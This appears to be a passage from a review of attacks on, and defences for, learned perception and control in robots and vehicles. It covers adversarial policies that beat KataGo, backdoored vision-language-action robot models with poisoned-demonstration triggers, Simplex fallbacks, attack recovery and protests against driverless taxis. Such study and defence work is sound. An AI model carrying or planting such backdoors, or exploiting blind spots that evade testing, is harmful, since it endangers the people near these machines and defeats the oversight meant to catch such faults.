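When the attackers had to pass the first two checks, their success rate on the four tracking models fell by at most about ten percentage points, and on one model it rose. The VOGUES result is less certain than the others because its developers hadn't released one of its models, so Xie's team had to rebuild it.

PercepGuard would have scored respectably against the original attacks, but that score would have been almost no guide to its value against an attacker who knew it was there. A fair test has to let the attacker optimise against the defence as well as the model. The same is true of detectors for stealthy attacks on industrial plants.

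### Adversarial training and certified defences

In adversarial training, engineers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct answers. This can make the model more robust to the kinds of change it was trained on, but an attacker can then optimise a new pattern against the improved model. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* tested this on models that estimate depth. After a model was trained further on scratched images, a new scratch pattern optimised against it still shifted its depth estimates. Image enhancement didn't solve the problem either, and in daylight two of the methods left roughly 30 to 45% of the shift.

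Rampazzi's group chose to repair the underlying weakness instead of adding more examples. They changed the traditional matching algorithm so that it recognises repeated patterns and avoids wrong matches, and they modified the learned models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. Their approach should hold up better against new stripes, but it addresses only attacks that rely on repetition.

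A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, gives such a proof for image classifiers under attack from a single patch:

1. It covers one region of the image at a time with a blank mask, using enough positions that at least one mask must hide the whole patch.
2. If the classifier gives the same answer for every mask, that answer is accepted.
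3. If some masks give a different answer from the majority, it adds a second mask to each of those images, again in every position. An answer that stays the same throughout is accepted. If there is none, the majority answer stands.

A wrong minority answer can't pass the third step, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back the correct answer. The proof applies to every image that the classifier would get right with any two masks in place. On a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, 62.1% of images met this condition for a square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. Accuracy on images with no attack was 83.9%, about one percentage point lower than without the defence. A larger drawback is computing time, since the classifier has to examine each picture dozens of times or more, and a moving vehicle has to react quickly.

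The other 37.9% of images have no guarantee, although an attack on them may still fail. The size limit is also hard to meet on the road, because a patch fills more of the picture as the vehicle approaches. A patch that covers 0.1% of the picture at 20 metres covers 2% at about 4.5 metres. A poster over a whole sign, or stickers in several places, would break the assumption of one small patch from the start.

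DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker extend certified protection to detectors. Their guarantees cover patches that hide objects, but not phantom obstacles or wrong distances. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence for the kind of tracker that their umbrella misled.

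## From 2017: attacks on learned decision-making

A machine can perceive its surroundings correctly and still choose a bad action. Engineers now often train a policy to choose actions instead of writing the rules by hand. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, for turning observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and receives a reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

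Let R(π, o) be the average reward of policy π against opponent o. Training raises the average over the opponents that turn up during training, while an attacker looks for the one opponent against which the policy does worst:

average case: E[ R(π, o) ]

worst case: min over all o of R(π, o).

Suppose a game program always loses to one style of play, which turns up in one training game in 10,000. Fixing this weakness would raise its average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. But an opponent who knows that style can win every game by using it.

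The first attacks on learned policies, in 2017, altered images in the same way as attacks on classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) examined policies for four Atari video games, trained by three methods, and found all of them vulnerable to small changes in the picture. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found such changes about ten times as effective as random noise. Attackers can rarely edit another machine's camera images, but they can often move around in front of the camera.

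### A runner that falls over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could defeat a policy through behaviour alone. They used simulated humanoid robots in several games, including one where a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. This method, called self-play, is supposed to prepare a policy for many opponents.

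The team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarding the blocker only for winning. The blocker could play the runner as often as necessary but had no access to the runner's network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, the team hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

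| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to exploit this runner | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal opponent but became almost unbeatable against the new blocker. The new blocker must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed.

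The attacker had found particular positions that made this runner fail. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. The method worked less well elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents.

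When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the new blocker, the blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play normal opponents. Mixing normal opponents into the retraining mostly solved that problem. The team then trained fresh blockers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. They tripped the runner by lying in its way, which suggests that the retrained runner was harder to confuse but still vulnerable to attack.

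### Beating KataGo

The simulated robots may have been vulnerable because they played worse than people would. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program then searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

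The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The team then added a rule against premature passing, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

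Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
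| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but a search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

Training the ring attack took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, so a ranking by playing strength does not reveal this kind of weakness.

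A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. Playing on a public server, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the method against four more Go programs. KataGo is very strong in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time in a match against it, to make the chances roughly equal.

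### Three defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions in which the ring attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08% of the program's training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

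Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, re-examined this defence after much more of the same training, and tested two others. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on big rings, so the team trained a new program built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

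They trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift", which exploits a rule against repeating positions | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, continuing from the ninth-round attacker | 42% at 65,536 visits |
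| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by an attacker from outside the nine rounds | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer program | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

None of the three defences withstood every new attack. The 4% in the table is the most encouraging result, because the outside attacker had stopped improving by then. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing used for the program it attacked, and the ninth-round attacker still won often against much deeper search.

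Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually let a program train against enough of them. The variations make little difference to people, because a novice who understands one ring can deal with the others.

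The transformer program even lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. This is evidence that the convolutional network is not the cause of the vulnerability, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that faces only opponents that choose moves as it does may never explore the positions the attack creates.

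*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network. On 24 games from Wang's group, the mixed network cut the attack's probability of success from 70.4% to 23.9%. This is progress on recorded games, but the earlier defences also did well against known attacks before a new attacker defeated them.

### How far the Go results apply to machines

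Go should in several ways be an easy game to defend. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the program has trained against opponents from the start. Making image classifiers more robust can reduce their accuracy on normal pictures, but Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no such basic trade-off. If defences fail in Go, a high average score is poor evidence that a delivery robot or driverless car can cope with someone trying to defeat it.

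The win rates in Go don't show how often an attack on a car would succeed. In Go the attacker makes half the moves, sees the whole board and can practise against a perfect copy of the victim. Someone near a car controls only a small part of what it encounters, and the car's reactions vary with speed, weather and sensor noise. Practising on a real car is slow and may be dangerous. An attacker can avoid some of this by using a simulator or a similar model, since the ring attack did work on other Go programs. However, the unmodified attacker won only 6.1% of games against one of those programs and 3.5% against another.

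Unlike a Go program, a robot can also slow down, stop or hand over to a fallback controller, and its designers can put hard limits on its actions outside the learned policy. Driving also isn't a contest with one winner. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible policy may be exploitable where players are supposed to cooperate, because a car that gives way to everyone will also give way to someone taking advantage.

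All these attackers trained against a victim that didn't change, an assumption that does fit physical machines well. Gleave and colleagues point out that makers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. The attacker then has plenty of time to find a weakness, which may be present in every machine running that model.

### Backdoors in robot policies

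An attacker who can influence training can create a weakness instead of searching for one. A robot with a backdoor, for example, works normally until its policy receives a chosen signal, called the trigger, which activates a hidden behaviour.

Recent research concentrates on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Engineers train these models to imitate demonstrations. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes the basic way to add a backdoor, which is to train on normal and poisoned demonstrations together and minimise

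E_normal ‖a − f(I, T)‖ + λ · E_poisoned ‖a* − f(I*, T*)‖.

In this formula, f is the model, I is the image, T is the instruction and a is the demonstrated movement. Starred symbols come from the poisoned demonstrations, in which the trigger is present and a* is the movement the attacker wants. The number λ sets the weight given to the backdoor. The first term keeps the robot performing its task well, so the backdoor does not show up in normal use.

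*BadVLA* (2025) tested a backdoor on OpenVLA, a publicly available model, in four groups of simulated household tasks. The unaltered model completed 95% to 98.3% of the tasks, depending on the group. The backdoored model performed almost as well until a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick appeared in view. The attack then succeeded in up to 100% of trials.

"Success" here means only that the robot failed at its task. *TMT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoors while a robot is running, gives an example in which the BadVLA robot moves away from the objects it should pick up. Other backdoors cause specific actions. One makes the robot open its gripper partway through a task, and another makes it pick up and carry a "toxic box" instead of the groceries it was asked for. *AttackVLA* (2025) used an object together with a phrase in the instruction to trigger a long sequence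 of movements chosen by the attacker.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal any of this. If the trigger appears by chance in one trial in 10,000, a run of 1,000 trials would not include it about 90% of the time. If it did appear, it would add one failure to the 30 or so already expected from a robot with a 97% success rate.

### What the attacker needs, and what defences remain

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations. They tested four models on the same four groups of tasks, and their backdoors consistently outperformed the earlier attacks they compared them with. The attacker has to run the final training as well as supply data, because the method also optimises the appearance, size and position of the trigger object, trains separate sets of added weights for normal and backdoor behaviour, and then merges them. Adding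 poisoned demonstrations to a shared collection would therefore not be enough. BadVLA also requires control of the training, since it changes the training objective. A more plausible attacker would be someone who publishes a doctored model for robot makers to download, or a contractor who trains one for them.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) presents a defence that robot owners can use without retraining the model. The model divides each image into small pieces and gives some more weight, or "attention", than others. A visual trigger tends to draw abnormal attention, so the defence finds and removes the pieces that show this pattern, then reconstructs the image without the trigger before the model chooses a movement. In tests on several real robots, it reliably removed the triggers, and the robots still performed their normal tasks.

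Cleaning the camera image can't remove a trigger located elsewhere in the model's input. TrapVLA's trigger is a few words at the start of the instruction. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses a false reading of the robot's joint positions, which the attacker feeds to the model at every step regardless of where the joints really are. This requires access to the robot's internal data, and an attacker with that access could often cause harm without a backdoor.

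An attacker who knows about the defence and controls training could also try to make a visual trigger draw less attention. Robot makers can reduce the risk earlier by checking who supplied a model and its demonstrations, and by limiting the robot's force, speed and reach with software that the learned policy cannot override.

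## From 2018: recovery while an attack is under way

Trusted software can set limits on a learned policy, and it can also take over the controls completely. Engineers worked out how to make this takeover safe long before anyone studied backdoors, because they wanted to use complicated control software that they couldn't prove correct.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented it as a way to change control software safely while the machine keeps running, and Sha set out the general argument in 2001. The design has three parts:

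- A complex controller does the work in normal conditions. It performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can test and verify it thoroughly.
- A decision module checks the machine's state at every step and gives control to the simple controller when necessary.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and one slow but verified. A short check shows whether the fast program's list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

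A command to a motor often has no such check. Simplex's decision module therefore tests only whether the simple controller could still save the machine after the command, and rejects the command if it could not. Sha's example of this in service is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software has a backup based on the older and simpler control rules of the 747. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The complex controller can also be a learned policy, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

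### The region from which recovery is possible

The switch has to come before the machine is in danger. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2b = 2²/4 = 1 metre to stop. If it is still moving at that speed half a metre from the wall, no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of safe states and depends on speed as well as position, since the same robot would need 4 metres at twice the speed.

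The decision module must also allow for whatever the complex controller might do before the next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the robot can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the robot could cover 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 metres per second. It would then need 1.21 metres to stop, so the switch must come at 1.42 metres from the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts.

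Most machines have more than two quantities to track, so engineers look for a formula that marks out the region. A common choice is the set of states x for which

xᵀPx < 1.

The matrix P turns the state into one number, roughly a squared distance from the desired state, and the region is shaped like a stretched ball. Engineers choose P and the simple controller together so that the region contains only safe states and the number always falls while the simple controller is running. A state that starts inside the region then cannot leave it. After a takeover, the decision module usually returns control only when the state is well inside the region, because otherwise control could keep switching between the two controllers.

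### When the backup uses the same false data

Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part and the simple part runs on time. The original design doesn't ensure this when the complex and simple parts run on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash the simple controller or the decision module, which removes the protection. Later versions of Sha's design put the simple controller and the decision module on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012), a version designed for security, also has the decision module monitor the main computer for signs of intrusion.

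Separate chips do not protect against false sensor data, and the safety proof holds only if the state estimate is correct. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the standard design, in which both controllers receive the same sensor readings and the decision module uses them to judge safety. If an attacker makes a robot's distance sensor read 1 metre too high, the switch to the simple controller happens 0.42 metres from the wall instead of 1.42 metres. The simple controller then brakes as designed, but the robot still hits the wall.

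The guarantee also assumes that the machine still moves as it did when engineers calculated the region. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, extended the design because physical damage can change the machine's behaviour so much that the old region no longer applies. To recover from an attack, a trusted controller also needs a trustworthy estimate of the state, a working computer to run on, and enough time.

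### The time limit

Suppose a car has 0.6 metres of spare width in its lane and false data makes it drift sideways at 0.3 metres per second. It leaves the lane after 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 seconds, so detection and recovery together have to take less than that.

The attack must be detected before the end of that time, because the car can't stop moving sideways at once. If it can decelerate sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, it will drift another 0.3² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.09 metres before it stops. Recovery must therefore begin by the time the car has drifted 0.51 metres, which is 1.7 seconds after the attack starts. If a detector needs 1.8 seconds, the car will still be in its lane when the alarm is raised, but it will leave the lane before it can stop drifting.

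A weaker attack gives the car more time to recover, but the detector usually takes longer to detect it. Studies that report only the share of attacks a detector catches therefore leave out how quickly it catches them, which a designer also needs to know.

### Going back to a trusted state

In 2018 Kong and co-authors proposed that a vehicle under attack should go back to data from before the attack and calculate its present state from there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020), added a deadline and a controller designed to meet it. Their method works as follows:

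1. In normal operation, the system stores its recent state estimates and commands. It treats the newest ones as suspect, because an attack may have begun that the detector hasn't noticed yet.
2. When the alarm goes off, the system discards the estimates made since the attack began and returns to the last trusted one.
3. It calculates forward from there with the rule x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k), where B describes how commands affect the state. The commands u were responses to false data, but the motors did carry them out, so the record of them is still useful.
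4. It works out the earliest moment at which the machine could reach an unsafe state. This is the deadline.
5. It looks for a series of commands that will bring the machine back to its target before the deadline without passing through an unsafe state.

Zhang and colleagues simulated five systems: a turning vehicle, an electric circuit, a motor, an aircraft's pitch control and a quadcopter. Each faced three attacks, which altered, delayed or replayed the readings. The method recovered the system in all 15 cases, and its calculations took between 1.8% and 55% of the time available in one control step.

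For the turning vehicle, the team set the alarm to go off 1.6 seconds after the attack began. That used up 96% of the time available and left three control steps, or 0.06 seconds, for recovery. The new method met the deadline, but the 2018 method did not.

Several assumptions in these tests favoured the method. The team chose the detection times and assumed that the detector also reports when the attack started. If the reported start is too late, the "trusted" state already contains false data, and the error carries into every prediction. An attacker who begins with a very slow drift makes the start hard to find. In the turning-vehicle test, the model's error was below one ten-millionth, and no model of a car on a wet road will be that accurate. Zhang and colleagues also do not guarantee that a safe series of commands will exist, since the vehicle may already be too close to danger.

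### Replacing a sensor with a model

According to Zhang and colleagues, the most common response in earlier work was to ignore the attacked sensors, estimate the missing readings and keep using the original controller. In 2020 Hongjun Choi and co-authors did this with "software sensors", which use a model of the vehicle to predict each physical sensor's reading. The vehicle switches to the prediction when the actual reading differs too much from it. They tested the method on six vehicle systems, including a real quadcopter and rover, and reported that it prevented crashes during attacks on several sensors.

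A model can replace a sensor only for a short time, because its predictions don't account for unexpected events outside the vehicle. If an unexpected wind pushes a drone sideways at 0.5 metres per second while the drone is relying on predicted positions, it will be 5 metres off course after ten seconds, and the predictions will not show the error. Zhang and colleagues add that the original controller is not guaranteed to keep the vehicle safe during this period, and that the approach does not ensure that recovery finishes in time.

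The vehicle drifts less if it replaces only the readings from the sensors under attack and keeps using the others. To do this, it must identify the attacked sensors, and the residuals may not show which ones they are, as in the case of the car with two position readings 3 metres apart. In 2024, Pritam Dash and co-authors tested DeLorean, a system that looks for the sensors whose errors could have caused the vehicle's abnormal state and rebuilds only their readings from stored data. It recovered from 93% of attacks on four real and two simulated vehicles.

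Isolation also creates a new vulnerability. If attackers can make an uncompromised sensor's readings look false, the vehicle will discard that sensor and rely more heavily on the ones they control.

### Restarting from clean software

All these methods assume that the vehicle's own computer has not been compromised. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) assumed instead that an attacker will eventually control all the software. They rely on the fact that reloading a computer from memory that nobody can overwrite removes any intruder, at least briefly, and that a physical machine takes time to go from a safe state to an unsafe one, even when an attacker fully controls it.

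1. After each restart, the computer keeps its network and other outside connections off, so no intruder can get in.
2. The simple controller runs the machine. Meanwhile the computer calculates how long it could safely leave an attacker in charge.
3. It sends this time to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart.
4. It turns on the connections and the normal controller.
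5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer, whatever the software is doing.

If an attacker could have control for a time δ and a restart takes Tᵣ, the machine must stay safe for δ + Tᵣ under the worst possible commands. It must also end up in a state from which the simple controller can safely return it to the recoverable region. If no δ meets both conditions, the connections stay off until the simple controller has moved the machine further from danger.

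Suppose a warehouse must stay below 25 °C, is now at 20 °C, and can heat up by at most 0.2 °C a minute. An attacker would need at least 25 minutes to overheat it. If a restart takes one minute, the timer can allow up to about 24 minutes of normal work before the next one. If an attacker could crash a drone in 1 second and a restart took 0.6 seconds, the drone could work for at most 0.4 seconds between restarts, so it would spend most of its time restarting.

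Abdi and colleagues tested the design against several emulated attacks on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse temperature system. They describe the loss of working time as negligible for slow processes such as temperature control and larger for unstable machines such as aircraft. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates the method with a drone that an attacker has turned towards a forbidden zone. The timer restarts the computer before the drone gets there.

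The restart does not repair the flaw that let the attacker in, so the same attack may work again minutes later. The safety guarantee also requires accurate sensor readings, and Abdi and colleagues exclude jamming and other physical interference with the sensors. Zhang's method can cope with the loss of every sensor but needs a computer that has not been compromised. An attacker who can spoof the sensors and break into the computer defeats both methods. Combining them would not help much, because the clean software would have no accurate readings to start from.

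### Replicas that differ

A machine with several copies of its software can switch to another when one fails. Identical copies share the same flaws, so designers make them differ.

One method gives each copy a different memory layout. Many attacks, including the kind of overflow used against car phones and the G1 robot, can depend on knowing where something is in memory. If two copies use entirely separate addresses, an attack aimed at one address works on at most one copy. The other crashes or gives a different answer, and a monitor detects the difference. Cox and co-authors built a web server on this principle in 2006. The method needs much more computing power, because every request has to run on every copy.

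Differences in memory don't help if the flaw is in the program's logic. A robot that accepts commands without a login will do so however its memory is arranged, and a false satellite position misleads every copy that uses it. Guarding against logical flaws requires different designs, as in N-version programming, and these have to share one budget. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, models the probability that a program works as e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent building it. With a complexity of 1 and a total effort of 10, a single program works 90.5% of the time. Three programs built with a third of the effort each work 74.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 83.3% of the time.

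The vote among three programs is more reliable than the single program only when there is enough effort to make the single program more than about 96% reliable, and only if the three fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's programs did not. Sha concluded that a small, simple and reliable core matters more than the number of versions. Aircraft makers do vary the hardware, as in the Boeing 777's flight computer, which has three channels, each with three processors from different manufacturers.

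In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) propose that a car regularly "shuffle" its software, communication channels and settings, so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. They didn't test the shuffling in their experiments, and it would require more safety testing, since every new combination needs the same tests as the old one.

### What false alarms cost

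A fallback is usually worse than the normal system at everything except avoiding a particular danger, so every false alarm carries some risk, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking.

Suppose an attack occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving and would cause a crash half the time, and each switch to the fallback has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. Over those 10,000 hours, a detector that catches every attack but raises one false alarm every ten hours would prevent 0.5 crashes on average and cause 0.01. With one false alarm a minute, it would trigger 600,000 needless switches and cause 6 crashes, 12 times as many as it prevents.

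Tsai and colleagues measured false alarms on the QCar, a small self-driving model car made for research. They shone a laser into its depth camera and trained several kinds of classifier to recognise the attack from the car's behaviour. They report that the best classifier missed no attack samples and wrongly flagged 4% of normal samples. Those figures come from one test set, which they also used to choose the alarm threshold, and the averages over five test sets are much worse.

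| | Average over five test sets | Test set used for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples as a share of the data | 49% | 78% |
| Attack samples missed | 10.6% | 0% |
| Normal samples wrongly flagged | About 22%, calculated from the published averages | 4.0% |

Even at 4%, a car that took ten samples a second would have a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average. Waiting for three flagged samples in a row would cut the rate to about 0.006% if errors in successive samples were independent. They seldom are, because whatever confuses the detector, such as low sun, tends to last for more than one sample. Waiting also uses up part of the time limit.

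### Function kept over a mission

Designers who want to compare recovery methods need a way to score them. A common measure is the average share of normal function that the system keeps during a mission of length T:

score = (1/T) ∫ F(t) dt,

where F(t) is 1 when the system works normally and 0 when it does nothing useful. If a robot works at 100% for 40 seconds, at 40% for the next 30 and at 80% for the last 30, its score is 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 76%.

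A robot could score the same 76% by working a little slowly throughout, or by working perfectly for 76 seconds and then breaking down permanently. The average can also rank a dangerous machine above a cautious one. A car that drives normally for 99 seconds and spends one second out of control in the oncoming lane scores 99%, while a car that detects the attack and waits safely at the roadside for 30 seconds scores 70%. A score for a machine that can hurt people should therefore come with the recovery time, the worst value of F, and a separate record of any moment outside the safe states.

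Alexander Kott, of the US Army's research laboratory, and co-authors tried to put such measurements on an experimental footing. In work published in 2022 and 2023, they ran a modelled truck along a route many times while malicious software reduced its performance. The truck's defensive software and its physical ability to absorb damage, which they together call "bonware", pushed the performance back up. They fitted the results with simple equations, of which one basic form is

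dF/dt = B(1 − F) − MF.

Here M is the rate at which the attack removes function, and B is the rate at which the defences restore it. If both stay constant, F settles at B / (B + M). With B = 0.3 and M = 0.1 per second, the truck ends up at 75% of normal function. Two trucks may have the same average for one mission but different values of B, and the one with the higher B should do better in a long attack. The equation treats all damage as repairable, so it can describe a slow truck but not a crashed one. The values of B and M are specific to the attacks in the experiment, and a different attacker may produce different ones.

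### Two frameworks from 2026

Tsai and colleagues divide a self-driving car into layers, such as perception, decision-making and control, and give each one backups. A coordinator monitors the layers and switches one to its backup when something seems wrong. They tested recovery against one attack, which changed the object-recognition program's files. The car's computer regularly calculates a fingerprint of those files and compares it with a stored one. If the two differ, a backup program takes over while the computer restores the original files.

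The check found every change at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, whether it ran every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. In one published run, the car detected the attack within 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002. In another run, it kept driving and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds after the attack. The 0.030-second detection time is probably a favourable case. With checks 5 seconds apart, a change at a random moment would go unnoticed for 2.5 seconds on average, and a car at 1.75 metres per second would travel more than 4 metres in that time. For the laser attack on the camera, the team tested only detection, not recovery.

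Tsai and colleagues' attack changed exactly the files that the computer was checking, and they do not describe an attacker who knew about the defence. An attacker who knew which files were checked could leave them alone and alter the program in memory while it ran. Because the check runs on the main computer, an attacker who controlled that computer might also switch off the check. Abdi's separate timer is meant to prevent this kind of interference.

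Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, simulated a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, that had to drive to a place or carry a bottle. During an attack, their software checks whether the attacker has compromised a device that the task requires, whether performance has fallen too far, and whether repairing some of the devices would solve both problems. If it finds either problem and no repair is possible, the robot halts.

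The software calculates performance from the number of compromised devices:

performance = e^−(a × required devices + b × other devices).

In one test, b was 0.2 and the limit was 0.72. When the attackers stopped both arms, which the robot didn't need for driving, performance fell to e^−0.4 = 0.67 and the robot halted. When a repair was available, the software restored one arm, which raised performance to about 0.82, and the robot finished the task. In a harder test, also with a repair available, the attack hit the wheels as well as an arm, and the task took 1.8 seconds (9%) longer.

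This score depends on settings that the designers choose and doesn't measure what the robot can do. A disabled arm has no effect on a robot that is only driving, yet two disabled arms were enough to stop it. With other settings, an attack on the left wheels lowered the score only to 0.86.

The eight test scenarios covered every combination of answers, and Imrell and colleagues conclude that the software behaved as its definitions require. One result is unclear because the text describes the scenario as completed, but a table lists it as halted. The tests checked whether the program follows its own rules. They don't show how often a real robot would survive, because the team made every attack detectable and every available repair successful.

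The attacker knew which devices the robot had and how to attack each one, but not which ones the software required, how it made decisions or how the detector worked. An attacker who knew these things could easily have stopped the robot by attacking one well-chosen device, because the software halts the robot whenever a required device is compromised and can't be repaired, even if performance is still within the limit.

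## From 2023: people who obstruct driverless fleets

In the PR2 simulations, an attacker had to disable part of the robot to make it halt. Driverless taxis also halt when they can't tell whether it is safe to go on. People on the street have learned to make them halt without tampering with the software, often using only a traffic cone.

### Cones on bonnets

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns for walking, cycling and public transport, held a "Week of Cone". Its members put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, a General Motors company. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. A reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members on the night of 8 July. They met at about 9.30 pm and reached their third and last car at 10.40. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors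 Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) puts the total at dozens of cars over a few months.

KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that neither company would explain why this works. On the road, a cone marks an area that cars must not enter. A cone on the bonnet stays in front of the car whichever way it turns, and may also block a sensor's view. The software therefore probably finds no safe direction to move.

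The group wanted to influence the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, which was about to decide whether both companies could carry paying passengers at all hours. One member told Curry that residents had never agreed to be "human guinea pigs" (*San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*, 2023). The group also complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and recorded people for the police. TechSpot reports that city officials had counted 90 incidents involving the two fleets in about six months.

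Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise up to 300 at night, so three cars in an evening was less than 1% of the total. The protest drew millions of views online, but the commission approved the expansion in August by three votes to one.

### Fires, fifty orders and eggs

On 10 February 2024 an empty Waymo car stopped at a street party in San Francisco's Chinatown (Future of Being Human, *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future*). KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco* reports that 10 to 15 people surrounded the car, broke a window and threw in a firework, which set it alight. Nobody was hurt, and the reports give no motive. Mayor London Breed called it an isolated incident.

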